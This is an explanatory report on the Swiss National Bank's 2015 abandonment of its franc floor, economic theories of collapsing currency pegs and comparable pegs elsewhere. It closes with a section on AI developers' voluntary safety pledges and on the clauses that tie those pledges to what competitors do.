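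There is reason to doubt that it would, because much of the January demand probably came from people preparing for the European decision on the 22nd. Simon Derrick, a strategist at BNY Mellon, told Euromoney that the Swiss National Bank expected a huge surge of buyers in the week ahead and saw little reason to sell them francs at an artificially cheap rate. That is a good reason not to trade that week, but a surge before a known date doesn't show that demand would have stayed high afterwards.

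In *Foreign exchange interventions under a one-sided target zone regime*, a Bundesbank discussion paper, Hertrich (2020) tried to estimate the purchases from market data. He starts from a "fundamental", which combines the money supply with outside shocks to the demand for francs and moves at random. The exchange rate follows the fundamental down unless there is a floor, in which case the Swiss National Bank creates just enough francs to stop the fall each time the rate reaches 1.20. Expected purchases over a month are the difference between the fundamental's average level with the floor and without it. Hertrich calculates this difference much as a trader would price an option. The estimate rises when the euro is close to 1.20 francs and when option prices imply bigger swings in the exchange rate.

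His method tracks the floor's history well. The fitted one-month estimates have a correlation of about 0.93 with the weekly growth of sight deposits, his stand-in for the bank's undisclosed purchases. The expected purchases for the month ahead were:

| Date | Expected purchases over one month, in billions of francs |
|---|---|
| Peak, spring 2012 | 50.9 |
| 19 November 2014 | 30.4 |
| 14 January 2015 | 14.8 |

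Hertrich concluded that the purchases might have been large, which was consistent with the bank's statements. His figures support that conclusion less firmly than he suggests. His estimate for the eve of the exit was half his figure for November and about a seventh of Zurbrügg's.

The low figure does not refute Jordan, though, because he argued that pressure on the franc would now be in one direction, and Hertrich's model cannot test that. Hertrich assumed that the floor was perfectly credible and that the fundamental had no trend, so pressure was as likely to fade as to build. On those assumptions, expected purchases grow proportionally less than the length of the period. In one of his illustrations, lengthening the period from one month to a year multiplies them by 3.5 rather than 12.

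### Losses, cantons and politics

Some observers thought that the bank was hiding a simpler motive. Fortune (2015) argued that the bank was most concerned about politics, in a country attached to hard money, and about shareholders who feared losses on its foreign currency. According to Business Recorder (2016), the cantons, Switzerland's regional governments, receive part of the bank's profits, and this payment has determined whether some of them ran a budget surplus or a deficit.

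Dropping the floor caused the loss, so a board that cared only about the next set of accounts would have kept the floor. Analysts at Société Générale put the bank's reserves at almost 500 billion francs, about 45% of them in euros. A fall in the euro from 1.20 to 1.00 francs would cost the bank about 37 billion francs on euro holdings worth some 225 billion. The bank had a cushion in its record 2014 profit of 38 billion francs, which The Local's *Swiss central bank to post massive loss* noted. That profit may have made the exit easier to bear, but nothing indicates that the board waited for it.

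Fear of larger losses later fits the facts better. This explanation is a blunter version of part of the official account, and Danthine admitted to the fear. He said that even at its existing size, the bank could lose more than its capital in a single year, and that a long run of losses could end its payouts to the cantons and raise doubts about its ability to keep prices stable. Economists have since built this into a theory of "reverse speculative attacks", in which a central bank sets a limit on the losses it will risk, as the Minneapolis Fed explains.

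The Swiss National Bank later tolerated a far larger balance sheet and far larger losses than it had feared in 2015. Its balance sheet stood at 1,057 billion francs at the end of 2021, and it lost 132.5 billion in 2022, according to its *Annual Report 2022*. It paid nothing to the state for two years in a row but continued to set monetary policy. The board could not have known in 2015 how that would turn out, but the episode makes it hard to argue that the bank had reached a fixed limit when it gave up the floor.

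Markus Brunnermeier and Harold James, an economist and a historian at Princeton, argued in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Making sense of the Swiss shock* that the bank acted mainly because of domestic political criticism, not because a speculative run forced it to. Conservatives disliked the risk on the euro holdings and had forced the gold referendum. Hertrich likewise thought the bank feared a second referendum that might limit its independence.

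The timing is a problem for this explanation, because voters had rejected the gold initiative six weeks before the exit and the critics had just lost. Brunnermeier and James answer that the falling euro and the prospect of European bond-buying increased the pressure again. If so, domestic politics helps explain how much cost the bank would tolerate, but the cost itself came from abroad. Brunnermeier and James also compare the exit with 1971, when the German government floated the mark against the Bundesbank's wishes. In Switzerland the central bankers made the decision themselves, and by Jordan's account they were unanimous.

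### Could the floor have held?

Sumner denied that the bank had to choose between the floor and a manageable balance sheet. He argued that letting the franc rise relieves the pressure for a while, because the rate moves closer to what speculators think it should be. But their view of the right rate depends on what they expect the bank to do next. A stronger franc lowers inflation and interest rates, which makes it cheaper to hold francs, and it confirms the belief that the franc always goes up in the end. More people then want francs, and the bank has to buy more foreign currency than before.

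He made this prediction within weeks of the exit, in *The issue SNB defenders don't address* on The Money Illusion. On Econlib in 2017, he said he had been right because the SNB's balance sheet had "expanded massively". His better evidence came from Denmark. The Danish krone was also pegged to the euro, and investors betting on a Swiss-style exit attacked it in early 2015. The Danish central bank bought large amounts of foreign currency for a short time and kept the peg. Once speculators accepted that the bank was serious about defending the peg, its assets fell back to normal.

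The growth of the Swiss National Bank's balance sheet after 2015 shows that purchases continued without the floor, but not that keeping the floor would have required fewer of them. Without a floor, the bank could choose when to buy, and it paid less than 1.20 francs per euro. Part of the growth also came from shocks that nobody foresaw in 2015. In March 2021 Zurbrügg said that the bank had spent 100 billion francs in the past year, according to investingLive's *Swiss National Bank Chair Jordan ... nope, vice-Chair Zurbruegg*. Sumner also describes the balance sheet as fairly stable for much of the time the floor was in place, which gives little weight to the purchases of 2012.

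The economist John Cochrane, whom Sumner quotes, thought the exit was almost unavoidable. If the European Central Bank created euros to buy bonds, the Swiss would soon be "awash" in them, and after a big loss the Swiss National Bank might have to ask the government for new capital. That is a formality in an economic model, but Cochrane expected it to be a political nightmare. He agreed with Sumner, though, that investors bought francs because they thought the floor was temporary. The Danes had persuaded investors that their peg would last, whereas the Swiss had let it be known that their floor would end some day. Danthine later said that its end had been "absolutely certain", according to Central Banking's *SNB's Danthine*.

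Sumner also found it hard to call the exit inevitable when markets expected the opposite, unless the bank had inside information, and he had seen no plausible argument that it did. He was probably wrong about the inside information, because the board knew how much it was buying in January and outsiders such as Maher did not. But the board could tell from this only that the cost had jumped, not that it would stay high. The Danish case suggests that the Swiss could have kept the floor through 22 January to find out, at the risk of a further loss in the tens of billions. Jordan's word "unsustainable" is best read as a judgement that the floor was no longer worth that risk.

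### What followed

The euro fell from 1.20 francs to about 0.85 within hours, before trading near 1.00 in the following weeks. The franc rose by as much as 41% against the euro, and the main Swiss share index dropped by up to 14% during the day. Among the foreign losses Hertrich lists, Citigroup, Deutsche Bank and Barclays lost 400 million dollars between them, and the investment firm Everest Capital had to close a fund with 830 million dollars in assets after losing much of that money.

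| | Before the exit | After the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss growth forecast for 2015 | about 2% | just under 1% |
| Swiss inflation forecast for 2015 | −0.1% | −1.1% |
| Swiss National Bank's annual result | 38 billion francs profit (2014) | 23.3 billion francs loss (2015) |

Cheaper oil accounts for part of the lower inflation forecast, but Jordan himself had warned on 5 January about the effects of a stronger franc. In July 2015 the bank expected to lose 50.1 billion francs, more than it eventually lost, according to Swissinfo's *SNB reports CHF23 billion loss* (2016). Because it had set aside earlier profits, it still paid a dividend and distributed a billion francs to the federal government and the cantons.

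Economists thought that the bank had also lost credibility. Karsten Junius of the bank J. Safra Sarasin predicted that "verbal interventions will hardly work any more", and George Buckley of Deutsche Bank said that the Swiss commentary now meant nothing, Bloomberg reported the day after the exit. Brunnermeier and James expected markets to be slower to believe any central bank's statements about future policy. Jordan maintained that the bank would have lost more credibility by clinging to a policy it no longer thought sustainable. By credibility he meant the chance that the bank would do what it thought right, while his critics meant the chance that it would keep its word.

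Junius's prediction was wrong the first time it was tested. On 27 January, newspapers published an interview in which Danthine said that the bank was "fundamentally prepared" to intervene again, and the franc fell to its weakest level against the euro since the exit. Some traders suspected that the bank was already intervening, so the interview may not fully explain the fall. Jordan did not lose his post over the exit and still held it in 2018.

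The bank kept intervening at its own discretion. It bought foreign currency for several years to hold the franc down, then sold 132.9 billion francs' worth in 2023 to strengthen the franc and limit imported inflation, according to Swissinfo's *SNB Held Off on FX Interventions After Trump Won Election*. It has not promised a particular rate again. The Edge Malaysia's *SNB will not avoid intervention because of Trump, says Schlegel* reported that Martin Schlegel, Jordan's successor, said in January 2025 that a new cap on the franc was not under discussion.

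When the Iran war drove the franc to its highest level in a decade in March 2026, the bank signalled that it was more willing to intervene but named no threshold. Schlegel said it took a "holistic" view of exchange rates and interest rates, according to Bloomberg's *SNB Takes ‘Holistic’ View on Franc’s Appreciation, Schlegel Says*. Investors cannot check whether the bank is following such a view as they could check the 1.20 rate, and the bank can change its policy without breaking a promise.

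## How economists explain abandoned pegs, and why some pegs last

Economists began modelling the collapse of pegs in the late 1970s, a few years after the postwar system of fixed exchange rates broke down. Their theories differ over whether a peg collapses because the central bank runs out of foreign currency or because the government is no longer willing to accept the economic harm of maintaining it.

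### When the reserves run out

Krugman (1979), in *A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises*, considered a government that props up its currency by selling foreign reserves. He later identified budget deficits as the underlying problem in such models, in *Balance Sheets, the Transfer Problem, and Financial Crises* (1999). The government prints money to cover its deficit, people exchange the extra money for foreign currency at the pegged rate, and the reserves shrink.

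Suppose a central bank defending a peg has reserves of 100 and loses 5 a month. The reserves would last twenty months, after which the currency would fall. No investor wants to hold it then, so each tries to sell before the others. They don't all sell in the first month, because the currency would not yet fall if it floated. The attack comes once the government has printed enough money that the currency, without reserves behind it, would start to fall below the peg. If that happens after twelve months, investors buy the remaining 40 at once, eight months before the reserves would otherwise have run out.

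The government in this model cannot choose when the peg ends. That makes the model a poor guide to Switzerland, whose central bank was selling francs it could create. Krugman noted that a government holding its currency down may face a different limit, when it finds the resulting inflation unacceptable. The Swiss central bank was worried about falling prices, so it was far from that limit.

### Doubts that make a peg expensive

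A peg can also collapse simply because investors expect it to, even when the government has the means to keep it for ever, as Obstfeld (1986) showed in *Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises*. In his models of the 1990s, the government chooses to keep the peg as long as defending it does less harm than abandoning it, and investors' doubts make defending it more harmful.

Doubts about a peg do harm mainly by raising interest rates. Investors who fear a devaluation want a higher return for holding the currency, and high interest rates hurt borrowers and destroy jobs. Obstfeld (1995), in *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features*, argued that the incentive to speculate against a currency depends on how much the speculation hurts the government. Jeanne, in *The Persistence of Unemployment Under a Fixed Exchange Rate Peg*, described a loop in which unemployment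 makes a devaluation seem more likely and the fear of devaluation adds to unemployment. He used it to explain the French franc crisis of 1992–93.

Suppose that abandoning the peg would cost the government 10, and that defending it would cost 4 if investors trust the peg and 12 if they don't. The government keeps the peg if investors trust it, because 4 is less than 10, and abandons it if they don't, because 12 is more than 10. Either belief therefore proves correct, even though the economy and the government's character are the same in both cases.

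If an outside shock, such as a recession or a change in another country's policy, raises the trusted cost to 11, the government would leave even if everyone trusted it. Investors who work this out stop trusting it, so exit is the only possible outcome.

Smaller shocks also matter, because they reduce how much doubt a peg can survive. For example, the cost of defending a peg might rise steadily with doubt, from 4 when investors see no chance of an exit to 12 when they are certain of one. A government willing to pay up to 10 would then hold on until investors put the chance at 75%. If a shock added 4 to the cost at every level of doubt, the government would still defend a fully trusted peg, at a cost of 8, but it would give up once investors put the chance of an exit at only 25%.

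A higher exit cost helps a peg survive but doesn't guarantee it. With an exit cost of 13 instead of 10, the government would have held the original peg even if nobody trusted it. After a shock that raised the cost of holding the peg to 11 with trust and 19 without it, an exit cost of 13 would again let the peg survive if people trusted it, but a panic could still end it.

Economists argued for years about how often panics of this kind happen. Krugman questioned the idea in *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?* (1996), but after the Asian crisis of 1997–98 he conceded, "I was wrong; Maury Obstfeld was right". *On the Fundamentals of Self-Fulfilling Speculative Attacks* (Burnside, Eichenbaum and Rebelo, 2000) took a middle position, in which economic conditions determine whether a crisis will come and beliefs determine when.

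### How keeping a promise uses up room

In *Credibility of Policies versus Credibility of Policymakers*, Drazen and Masson showed that a government can lose trust, rather than earn it, by defending a peg under pressure.

Suppose a government maintains a peg in good times but devalues if unemployment gets too high. Say its limit is 12%, and unemployment is 8% when a recession begins. The government defends the peg with high interest rates, and unemployment climbs to 11%. Investors learn that the government is tougher than they feared. If unemployment quickly returns to 8%, the peg is more credible than before. But if unemployment persists, the next recession starts from 11%, and one more percentage point is enough to end the peg. Investors who notice this will trust the peg less than they did before the government defended it.

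Drazen and Masson tested the idea using the gap between French and German interest rates, which widens when investors fear a devaluation of the French franc against the mark. The data supported the idea, but covered only one pair of countries.

The Swiss National Bank had no comparable problem with unemployment, but it kept the euros it bought in 2012, which increased its potential losses. This does not seem to have reduced investors' confidence in the floor. Jermann estimates that their confidence peaked in August 2014, when the bank still held nearly all those euros. Investors may have trusted the bank more because it had defended the floor in 2012, without allowing for how much less room it had to do so again.

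### Attacks on a currency that is too cheap

*Reverse Speculative Attacks* (Amador, Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) presents a model built with the Swiss floor in mind. In a reverse speculative attack, investors buy a currency because they expect it to rise, and the central bank meets the demand by creating money and buying foreign reserves with it. The bank can do this indefinitely, so the model uses two assumptions to explain why it would stop. The first is that everyone expects the bank to let the currency rise one day. The second is that the bank cannot accept a loss above a certain size in any one period, because the government would refuse to cover it.

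An example without interest payments shows how these assumptions bring the exit forward. A euro costs 1.00 in the home currency, and people expect it to fall to 0.80 some day. The bank owns 250 euros, so it would then lose 50, which is the most it can bear. If investors demand more of the home currency, the bank would have to own 300 euros to hold the rate, and would risk losing 60, which is more than it can bear. It therefore lets the euro fall to about 0.967 straight away. It loses about 8 on the 250 euros it already owns, but with 300 euros, a further fall to 0.80 would cost it about 50, which it can bear.

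The bank has reduced its total loss only slightly, from 60 to about 58, and has mostly split it between two periods. Martin (2016), in *Comments on “Reverse Speculative Attacks”*, noted that a lot depends on the bank's loss limit applying to each period separately. A bank that worried about its net worth would care about the sum of its losses over the years, and might behave quite differently. Central banks commonly hand their profits to the government each year, which leaves them less to draw on in a bad year. But the Swiss National Bank had kept some of its earlier profits, so a limit on each year's loss describes it only roughly.

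Martin also asked why a central bank should mind such losses at all. When the franc rises, the Swiss central bank still has as many euros as before, and as many francs are in circulation, so its power to steer the exchange rate seems undiminished. A default by a government whose bonds it owns would instead leave it with fewer euros to buy back its own money. The limit on currency losses must then come from accounting rules or politics, which can change. *Central Bank Independence and Risk Taking at the Zero Lower Bound* puts the bank's foreign currency loss in 2022 at about 17% of Switzerland's annual output, and that loss did not stop the bank from setting monetary policy.

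The assumption that everyone expects the currency to rise some day has better support. Amador and colleagues point out that three-month interest rates in francs stayed below those in euros throughout the floor, which suggests that investors accepted less interest because they expected the franc to gain. Most of the explanation depends on this assumption, because if nobody expected the peg to end, the bank would have no future loss to avoid and could hold the peg for as long as it liked.

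When investors expect a peg to end and the currency to fall, they drive its interest rates up, which hurts immediately. When they expect the currency to rise, they drive its rates down, which a central bank that fears deflation may even welcome. Once rates can fall no further, though, the bank cannot make its currency less attractive, and investors buy more of it. Amador and colleagues conclude that a peg that holds a currency down is most vulnerable when interest rates are near their lower limit.

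Switzerland had not quite reached that limit. Berhold and Stadtmann observe that the bank never took interest rates below zero while the floor was in place, and conclude that it did not defend the floor "whatever it takes". In December 2014 the bank announced a charge on sight deposits, but it gave up the floor a week before the charge was due to take effect.

The model reproduces the broad course of events, a large build-up of reserves followed by an exit, but not the size of the build-up. The Minneapolis Fed, where three of the four economists worked, reports that reserves grow twice as much in the model as they did in Switzerland.

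### A shock from abroad or a loss of trust?

The Swiss exit most resembles the outside-shock case in the worked example. Pressure on the floor rose as the European Central Bank prepared to buy bonds on a large scale, and none of the economists Bloomberg surveyed in the week before the exit expected the floor to end in 2015.

Option prices showed considerable doubt about the floor, but none of the three sets of estimates puts it much higher than in mid-2012, when the bank bought euros for months and kept the floor. Such a modest increase can hardly explain why the bank kept the floor then but abandoned it later. The larger changes were that the bank owned far more foreign currency than at the start of 2012 and now believed that the pressure would last.

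The size of the shock is harder to establish. To match the example, defending even a fully trusted floor would have to cost more than exiting, and nobody has shown that it did. Some people who bought francs in January 2015 were betting on the exit itself, and Denmark kept its peg while facing the same European policy. A shock that raised the cost of defending a trusted floor from 4 to 8, leaving the floor vulnerable to moderate doubts, fits the evidence about as well as one that raised that cost to 11.

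### When the other central bank stands aside

An exchange rate matters to the central banks of both currencies, and either bank can defend it. To keep the euro from falling below 1.20 francs, the European Central Bank could in principle have bought euros with francs from its reserves or raised its interest rates, but it had not promised to do either.

Germany and Japan were in the same position in 1971. Under the postwar Bretton Woods system, other countries pegged their currencies to the dollar. *I Don't Want Your Dollars* (Goldstein and Neumeyer, 2026) describes the end of Bretton Woods as a series of reverse speculative attacks. Credit was growing faster in the United States than in its partner countries, and investors exchanged dollars for marks and yen. Since the United States did not intervene, the partners' central banks had to buy all the dollars. In the paper's model, the peg collapses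 because the partners will hold only so many dollars, and investors rush to sell theirs before the partners reach that limit.

Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, bought about 2 billion dollars in the first three months of 1971, another billion in April, a billion more on 3 and 4 May, and another in the first forty minutes of trading on 5 May. It stopped trading that morning and abandoned the peg. Each billion equalled about half a percent of Germany's annual output. In August the Bank of Japan bought 4 billion dollars within two weeks, as much as in the previous seven months, and abandoned its peg too. That November the American treasury secretary, John Connally, reportedly told European ministers that the dollar was America's currency but their problem.

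Central banks had shared the burden earlier. From 1961 eight of them, including the American and the Swiss, pooled gold and sold it in London to hold its price at 35 dollars an ounce, dividing the cost by fixed quotas. The Bundesbank went further and refrained from exchanging its dollars for American gold, a commitment its president, Karl Blessing, put in writing in March 1967. France did the opposite, adding about 1.5 billion dollars' worth of gold to its reserves in 1965 and 1966, and left the pool in June 1967. After Britain devalued the pound that November, investors bought so much gold that the pool collapsed in March 1968.

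The gold pool lasted seven years, so support from other central banks can hold a price for a while. But each member's cost depended on whether the others stayed in, and the members did not change the American policy that was leading people to sell dollars.

### Five other pegs

The following pegs differ in how much help they had and in how they ended.

| Peg | Dates | Formal help from the other central bank | Outcome |
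|---|---|---|---|
| Pound to the German mark | October 1990 to September 1992 | Yes, at the edge of the permitted range | Investors forced Britain out |
| Argentine peso to the dollar | April 1991 to January 2002 | None | Default, and the peso lost over two-thirds of its value |
| Czech floor against the euro | November 2013 to April 2017 | None | Planned exit with little movement |
| Danish krone to the mark, later the euro | Since 1982 | Yes, at the edge of the permitted range | Still in place |
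| Hong Kong dollar to the US dollar | Since October 1983 | None | Still in place |

Britain had joined the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, in which governments agreed to keep their currencies within set ranges of one another. The Bundesbank had to buy pounds if the pound hit the bottom of its range, and it did so on 16 September 1992. But Germany was keeping interest rates high to control inflation after reunification, while Britain was in recession. Remarks by the Bundesbank's president, Helmut Schlesinger, had also led investors to think he favoured a devaluation. The British government raised its interest rate from 10% to 12% that morning and promised 15% for the next day, then left the mechanism in the evening.

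This seems to fit Obstfeld's model, since the doubts themselves made the peg so hard to defend. Reserves were also draining away, but the government could have kept interest rates at 15% for some time if it had been willing to deepen the recession. The Bundesbank bought pounds, as it was obliged to, but kept German interest rates at a level that made people want to sell them.

Denmark has the same kind of formal support from the European Central Bank, but relies more on its own monetary policy. The Danish central bank sets interest rates to keep the krone stable and leaves other aims to the government. When investors attacked the peg in early 2015, the bank defended it by cutting its deposit rate four times in under three weeks, to minus 0.75%, and the peg held. The Swiss had adopted the same rate on the day they gave up their floor.

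Hong Kong shows that a peg can last without help from abroad. Its monetary authority backs the money it issues with US dollars and accepts whatever interest rates follow from the peg. In October 1997, during the Asian crisis, the overnight rate briefly reached about 280%. Few governments would tolerate such rates, and investors who have seen one do so have less reason to bet against its peg again.

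Argentina wrote a similar promise into law. From April 1991 a statute fixed the peso at one dollar and required the central bank to back its money with reserves. Only Congress could change the rate, and a devaluation threatened to ruin the many Argentines who had borrowed in dollars, so the peg was very hard to abandon. The arrangement worked for most of the decade. Then the dollar rose, Brazil devalued its currency in January 1999, and Argentine exports became too expensive. The government kept the peg through more than three years of recession, until unemployment passed 18%. In December 2001 it froze bank deposits and defaulted on its debt, and in January Congress ended the peg. The economy shrank by about 11% in 2002.

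The law delayed the exit and made it far more damaging. Drazen and Masson's point about room for manoeuvre applies fairly strongly here, because each year spent defending the peg brought the country closer to the limit of what people would bear.

### The Czech exit

The Czech floor is the one most like the Swiss floor. On 7 November 2013 the Czech National Bank promised not to let the euro fall below 27 koruna. It was also responding to the threat of deflation, and it made the promise in much the same terms, with no limit on time or volume. Filáček and Král (2017), in *A look back at the discontinued exchange rate commitment*, published by the bank, recount that the bank intervened at the start to weaken the koruna and did not need to intervene again until the summer of 2015. European bond-buying and a strong domestic economy then pushed the koruna against the floor, and by March 2017 the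 bank's purchases had reached 75 billion euros.

The Czech floor differed from the Swiss one in what the central bank said about when it would end. The Czech bank published a date before which it would not end the floor. It called this a "hard commitment" and postponed the date several times as low inflation abroad persisted. It also published the exit date it thought likely. The last hard commitment expired at the end of March 2017, and the bank ended the floor on 6 April, at the first scheduled opportunity.

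Announcing in advance when a peg will end can be dangerous. *The EMS, the EMU, and the Transition to a Common Currency* (1991) examines European countries that were about to give up their own currencies. A government in that position loses little reputation by devaluing at the last moment. Investors foresaw this and demanded higher interest from the weaker countries well ahead of time. The Czech central bank avoided part of the problem by promising only that its peg would not end before a certain date. Investors could check whether it kept that promise, but they could not be sure when to bet on the peg's end.

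Speculators placed their bets anyway. The Czech central bank's reserves rose from 81.3 billion euros at the end of 2016 to 122.6 billion three months later, or from 47% to 70% of the country's annual output, according to figures in Business Recorder (2017). That was close to the share that had alarmed the Swiss. Yet Oman Observer's *Czech central bank scraps crown cap, currency firms* reported that the koruna rose by only 1.7% on the day of the exit. This was a loss of roughly 2 billion euros on reserves of that size.

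The koruna's rise was small partly because so many speculators had already bought the currency that few buyers remained, and some of those who had bought were looking for a chance to sell. The Czech National Bank's *Minutes of the extraordinary monetary policy meeting of the Bank Board* (2017) record that the board expected this. The governor, Jiří Rusnok, credited the warning. "We transparently communicated about the exit well in advance", he told GlobalMarkets in *Central Bank Governor of the Year, Central & Eastern Europe*.

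Switzerland probably could not have copied the Czech exit in January 2015. The franc is a refuge currency, so it has a much larger supply of new buyers than the koruna. The Czech board also left when inflation had reached its 2% target and the floor had served its purpose, whereas the Swiss left while prices were falling. A central bank can prepare people for an exit only if it leaves under the conditions it has described, and the Swiss bank had not disclosed the condition that mattered most. It could, however, have published an earliest exit date and renewed it in 2013, when nobody was attacking the floor.

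### How long pegs usually last

Klein and Shambaugh (2006), in *The Nature of Exchange Rate Regimes*, measured how long pegs lasted in 125 countries between 1973 and 2004. They counted a currency as pegged in a given year if its month-end rate stayed within 2% of a fixed value all year, whatever the government said its policy was. This gave them 398 pegs, each an unbroken run of pegged years. The median peg lasted two years, but a few very long ones raised the average to 4.67. About 44% ended after a single year, and only 30% reached five years.

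A peg that has already survived a while looks more likely to last. After three years, a peg had a more than 85% chance of lasting another year. The Swiss floor covered three full calendar years, 2012 to 2014, so it broke just as it reached that age. Jermann's highest estimate works out at an 81% chance of survival per year, so the investors who trusted the floor most had judged its odds about right by historical standards.

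These figures do not show that a peg strengthens with age, because weak pegs tend to break early and the ones still standing after three years may have been sounder from the start. Klein and Shambaugh also found that broken pegs often return. More than half of the floating periods in their data ended within three years.

In 2000, 36 countries had pegs that were at least five years old. Fourteen of them were African countries whose currencies were tied to the French franc with a guarantee from the French treasury. This was the most generous outside support in the sample, but it had not prevented a devaluation in 1994. The 36 also included Denmark, Hong Kong and Argentina. In *Exchange Rate Regimes in the Modern Era*, Rose later cited Denmark and Hong Kong as economies that fix their exchange rates, and Argentina as one that had stopped doing so.

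## 2023 to 2025: AI developers make safety pledges, some with clauses about rivals

### Eight promises to the White House

AI companies made their first major set of safety promises to a government in July 2023, when the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) lists the commitments. The companies promised to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks with governments and one another, and protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models could and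 could not do, study risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change.

None of the eight promises required a pause. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then released, so a company that stayed behind the leaders could sign without taking on any obligation. For the September signers, the White House changed the text to cover models more powerful than the company's own best. The White House set up no way to monitor whether companies kept their promises. Competitors probably had little effect on how hard the promises were to keep, because a company can hire testers and guard its model weights without delaying a product for long.

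### Promises to stop

Anthropic went further with its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels, with stricter safeguards at each level. Anthropic promised to pause training, delay release or both whenever a model reached a level before the required safeguards were in place.

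Anthropic would test a model each time its "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts better methods, grew fourfold. It aimed to set the tests to trigger a warning at about a sixth of the dangerous level, so that it would notice a danger before training reached it. For example, if a model narrowly avoided triggering the warning at 10 units of effective compute, Anthropic would test it again at 40, before the danger began at about 60. If a model triggered the warning and the security measures for the next level were not ready, Anthropic would stop training. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

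Outsiders could check little of this. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of its staff, reported to the board every quarter, and the board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. By 2025 Anthropic had added a roughly annual third-party review of whether it had followed its procedures, but the review did not cover whether its models were safe.

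OpenAI followed in December 2023 with the first version of its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), makes an unusually plain promise to "halt further development" of any model with "Critical" abilities until OpenAI has worked out what safeguards such a model would need. One way to reach that threshold is for AI to speed up research so much that, for several months in a row, a new generation of models takes a fifth as long to develop as it did in 2024. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough, but the company's leadership can reject its advice. A board committee oversees these decisions, and OpenAI brings in outside testers when it thinks a release calls for them and they are available.

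Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, calling it "exploratory" and aiming to have it fully in place by early 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2024). The company was also more cautious about promising a pause. Under the February 2025 version, its response to inadequate safeguards "may involve" putting release or development on hold.

Later in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of this kind and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. This turned the pause from one company's policy into something close to an industry promise, though again nobody could enforce it. Publication was easy to check. Wildeford reported that several companies published or updated their frameworks around the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According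 to METR, by December 2025 four more companies had joined the Seoul commitments and twelve companies had published frameworks, so at least eight of the twenty signers had not.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the published frameworks differ in their thresholds, in how often companies test, and in whether companies would delete a dangerous model's weights or only pause development.

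### What the developers wrote about competitors

Anthropic's first policy ruled out using competitors as an excuse for dangerous models. The company measured a model's danger against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. A footnote excluded other companies' language models from that baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom". If those models posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote, this did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The policy allowed one exception, an "extreme emergency" in which, for example, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions substantially, in consultation with governments.

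The second version, of October 2024, widened the exception to any frontier developer (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Under a footnote in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the exception applies if another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk for the world. Anthropic writes that because it would then be adding little to the danger, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

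This footnote made the pledge depend on what competitors did. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always contained language allowing Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a fair description of the policy from October 2024 onward, but hardly of the 2023 text.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) had a still broader clause. The company described some of its safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, and said its own adoption of the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It did not say how many competitors would have to fall short, or by how much. It reasoned that some safeguards do little good unless everyone applies them. For example, guarding one model's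 weights closely achieves less if thieves can steal an equally capable model from another company.

In its Frontier AI Framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it could not reduce the risk. The Center for AI Policy, in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, asked whether a model still "uniquely" enables an attack once another model could help with it. If not, a competitor's release could end Meta's duty to stop.

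OpenAI added the most detailed clause in April 2025, under the heading "Marginal risk". It applies if another developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability "without instituting comparable safeguards to the ones we have committed to". If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in the same area of capability. It may do so only under these conditions:

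- OpenAI judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It will "publicly acknowledge that we are making the adjustment".
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI put the clause more bluntly in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), its announcement of the new version: if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Critics focused on that line, according to Fortune (2025). The announcement also listed conditions for any adjustment, which make the clause stricter than Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's.

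Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) dropped the sentence about the company's adoption depending on others, but its tests for acceptable risk still refer to competitors. Under these tests, if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". The company can also treat its security as adequate if it matches that of comparable models elsewhere.

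| Clause | Can apply before the competitor has acted | Developer must announce its use | Developer must stay safer than the competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Not stated | No | No |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Yes | Only the overall level of risk | No |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No | No | No |

OpenAI's requirement to stay safer than the competitor limits how far its safeguards can fall, but the limit may be low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and a competitor releases an equally capable model that blocks 60%. OpenAI could go down to 61% and still be more protective. It might also meet the condition about overall risk, because people its model refused could already use the competitor's. If every developer had adopted this clause,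 none could use it to become the least safe. But one careless developer without such a clause would let all the others drop to just above its level.

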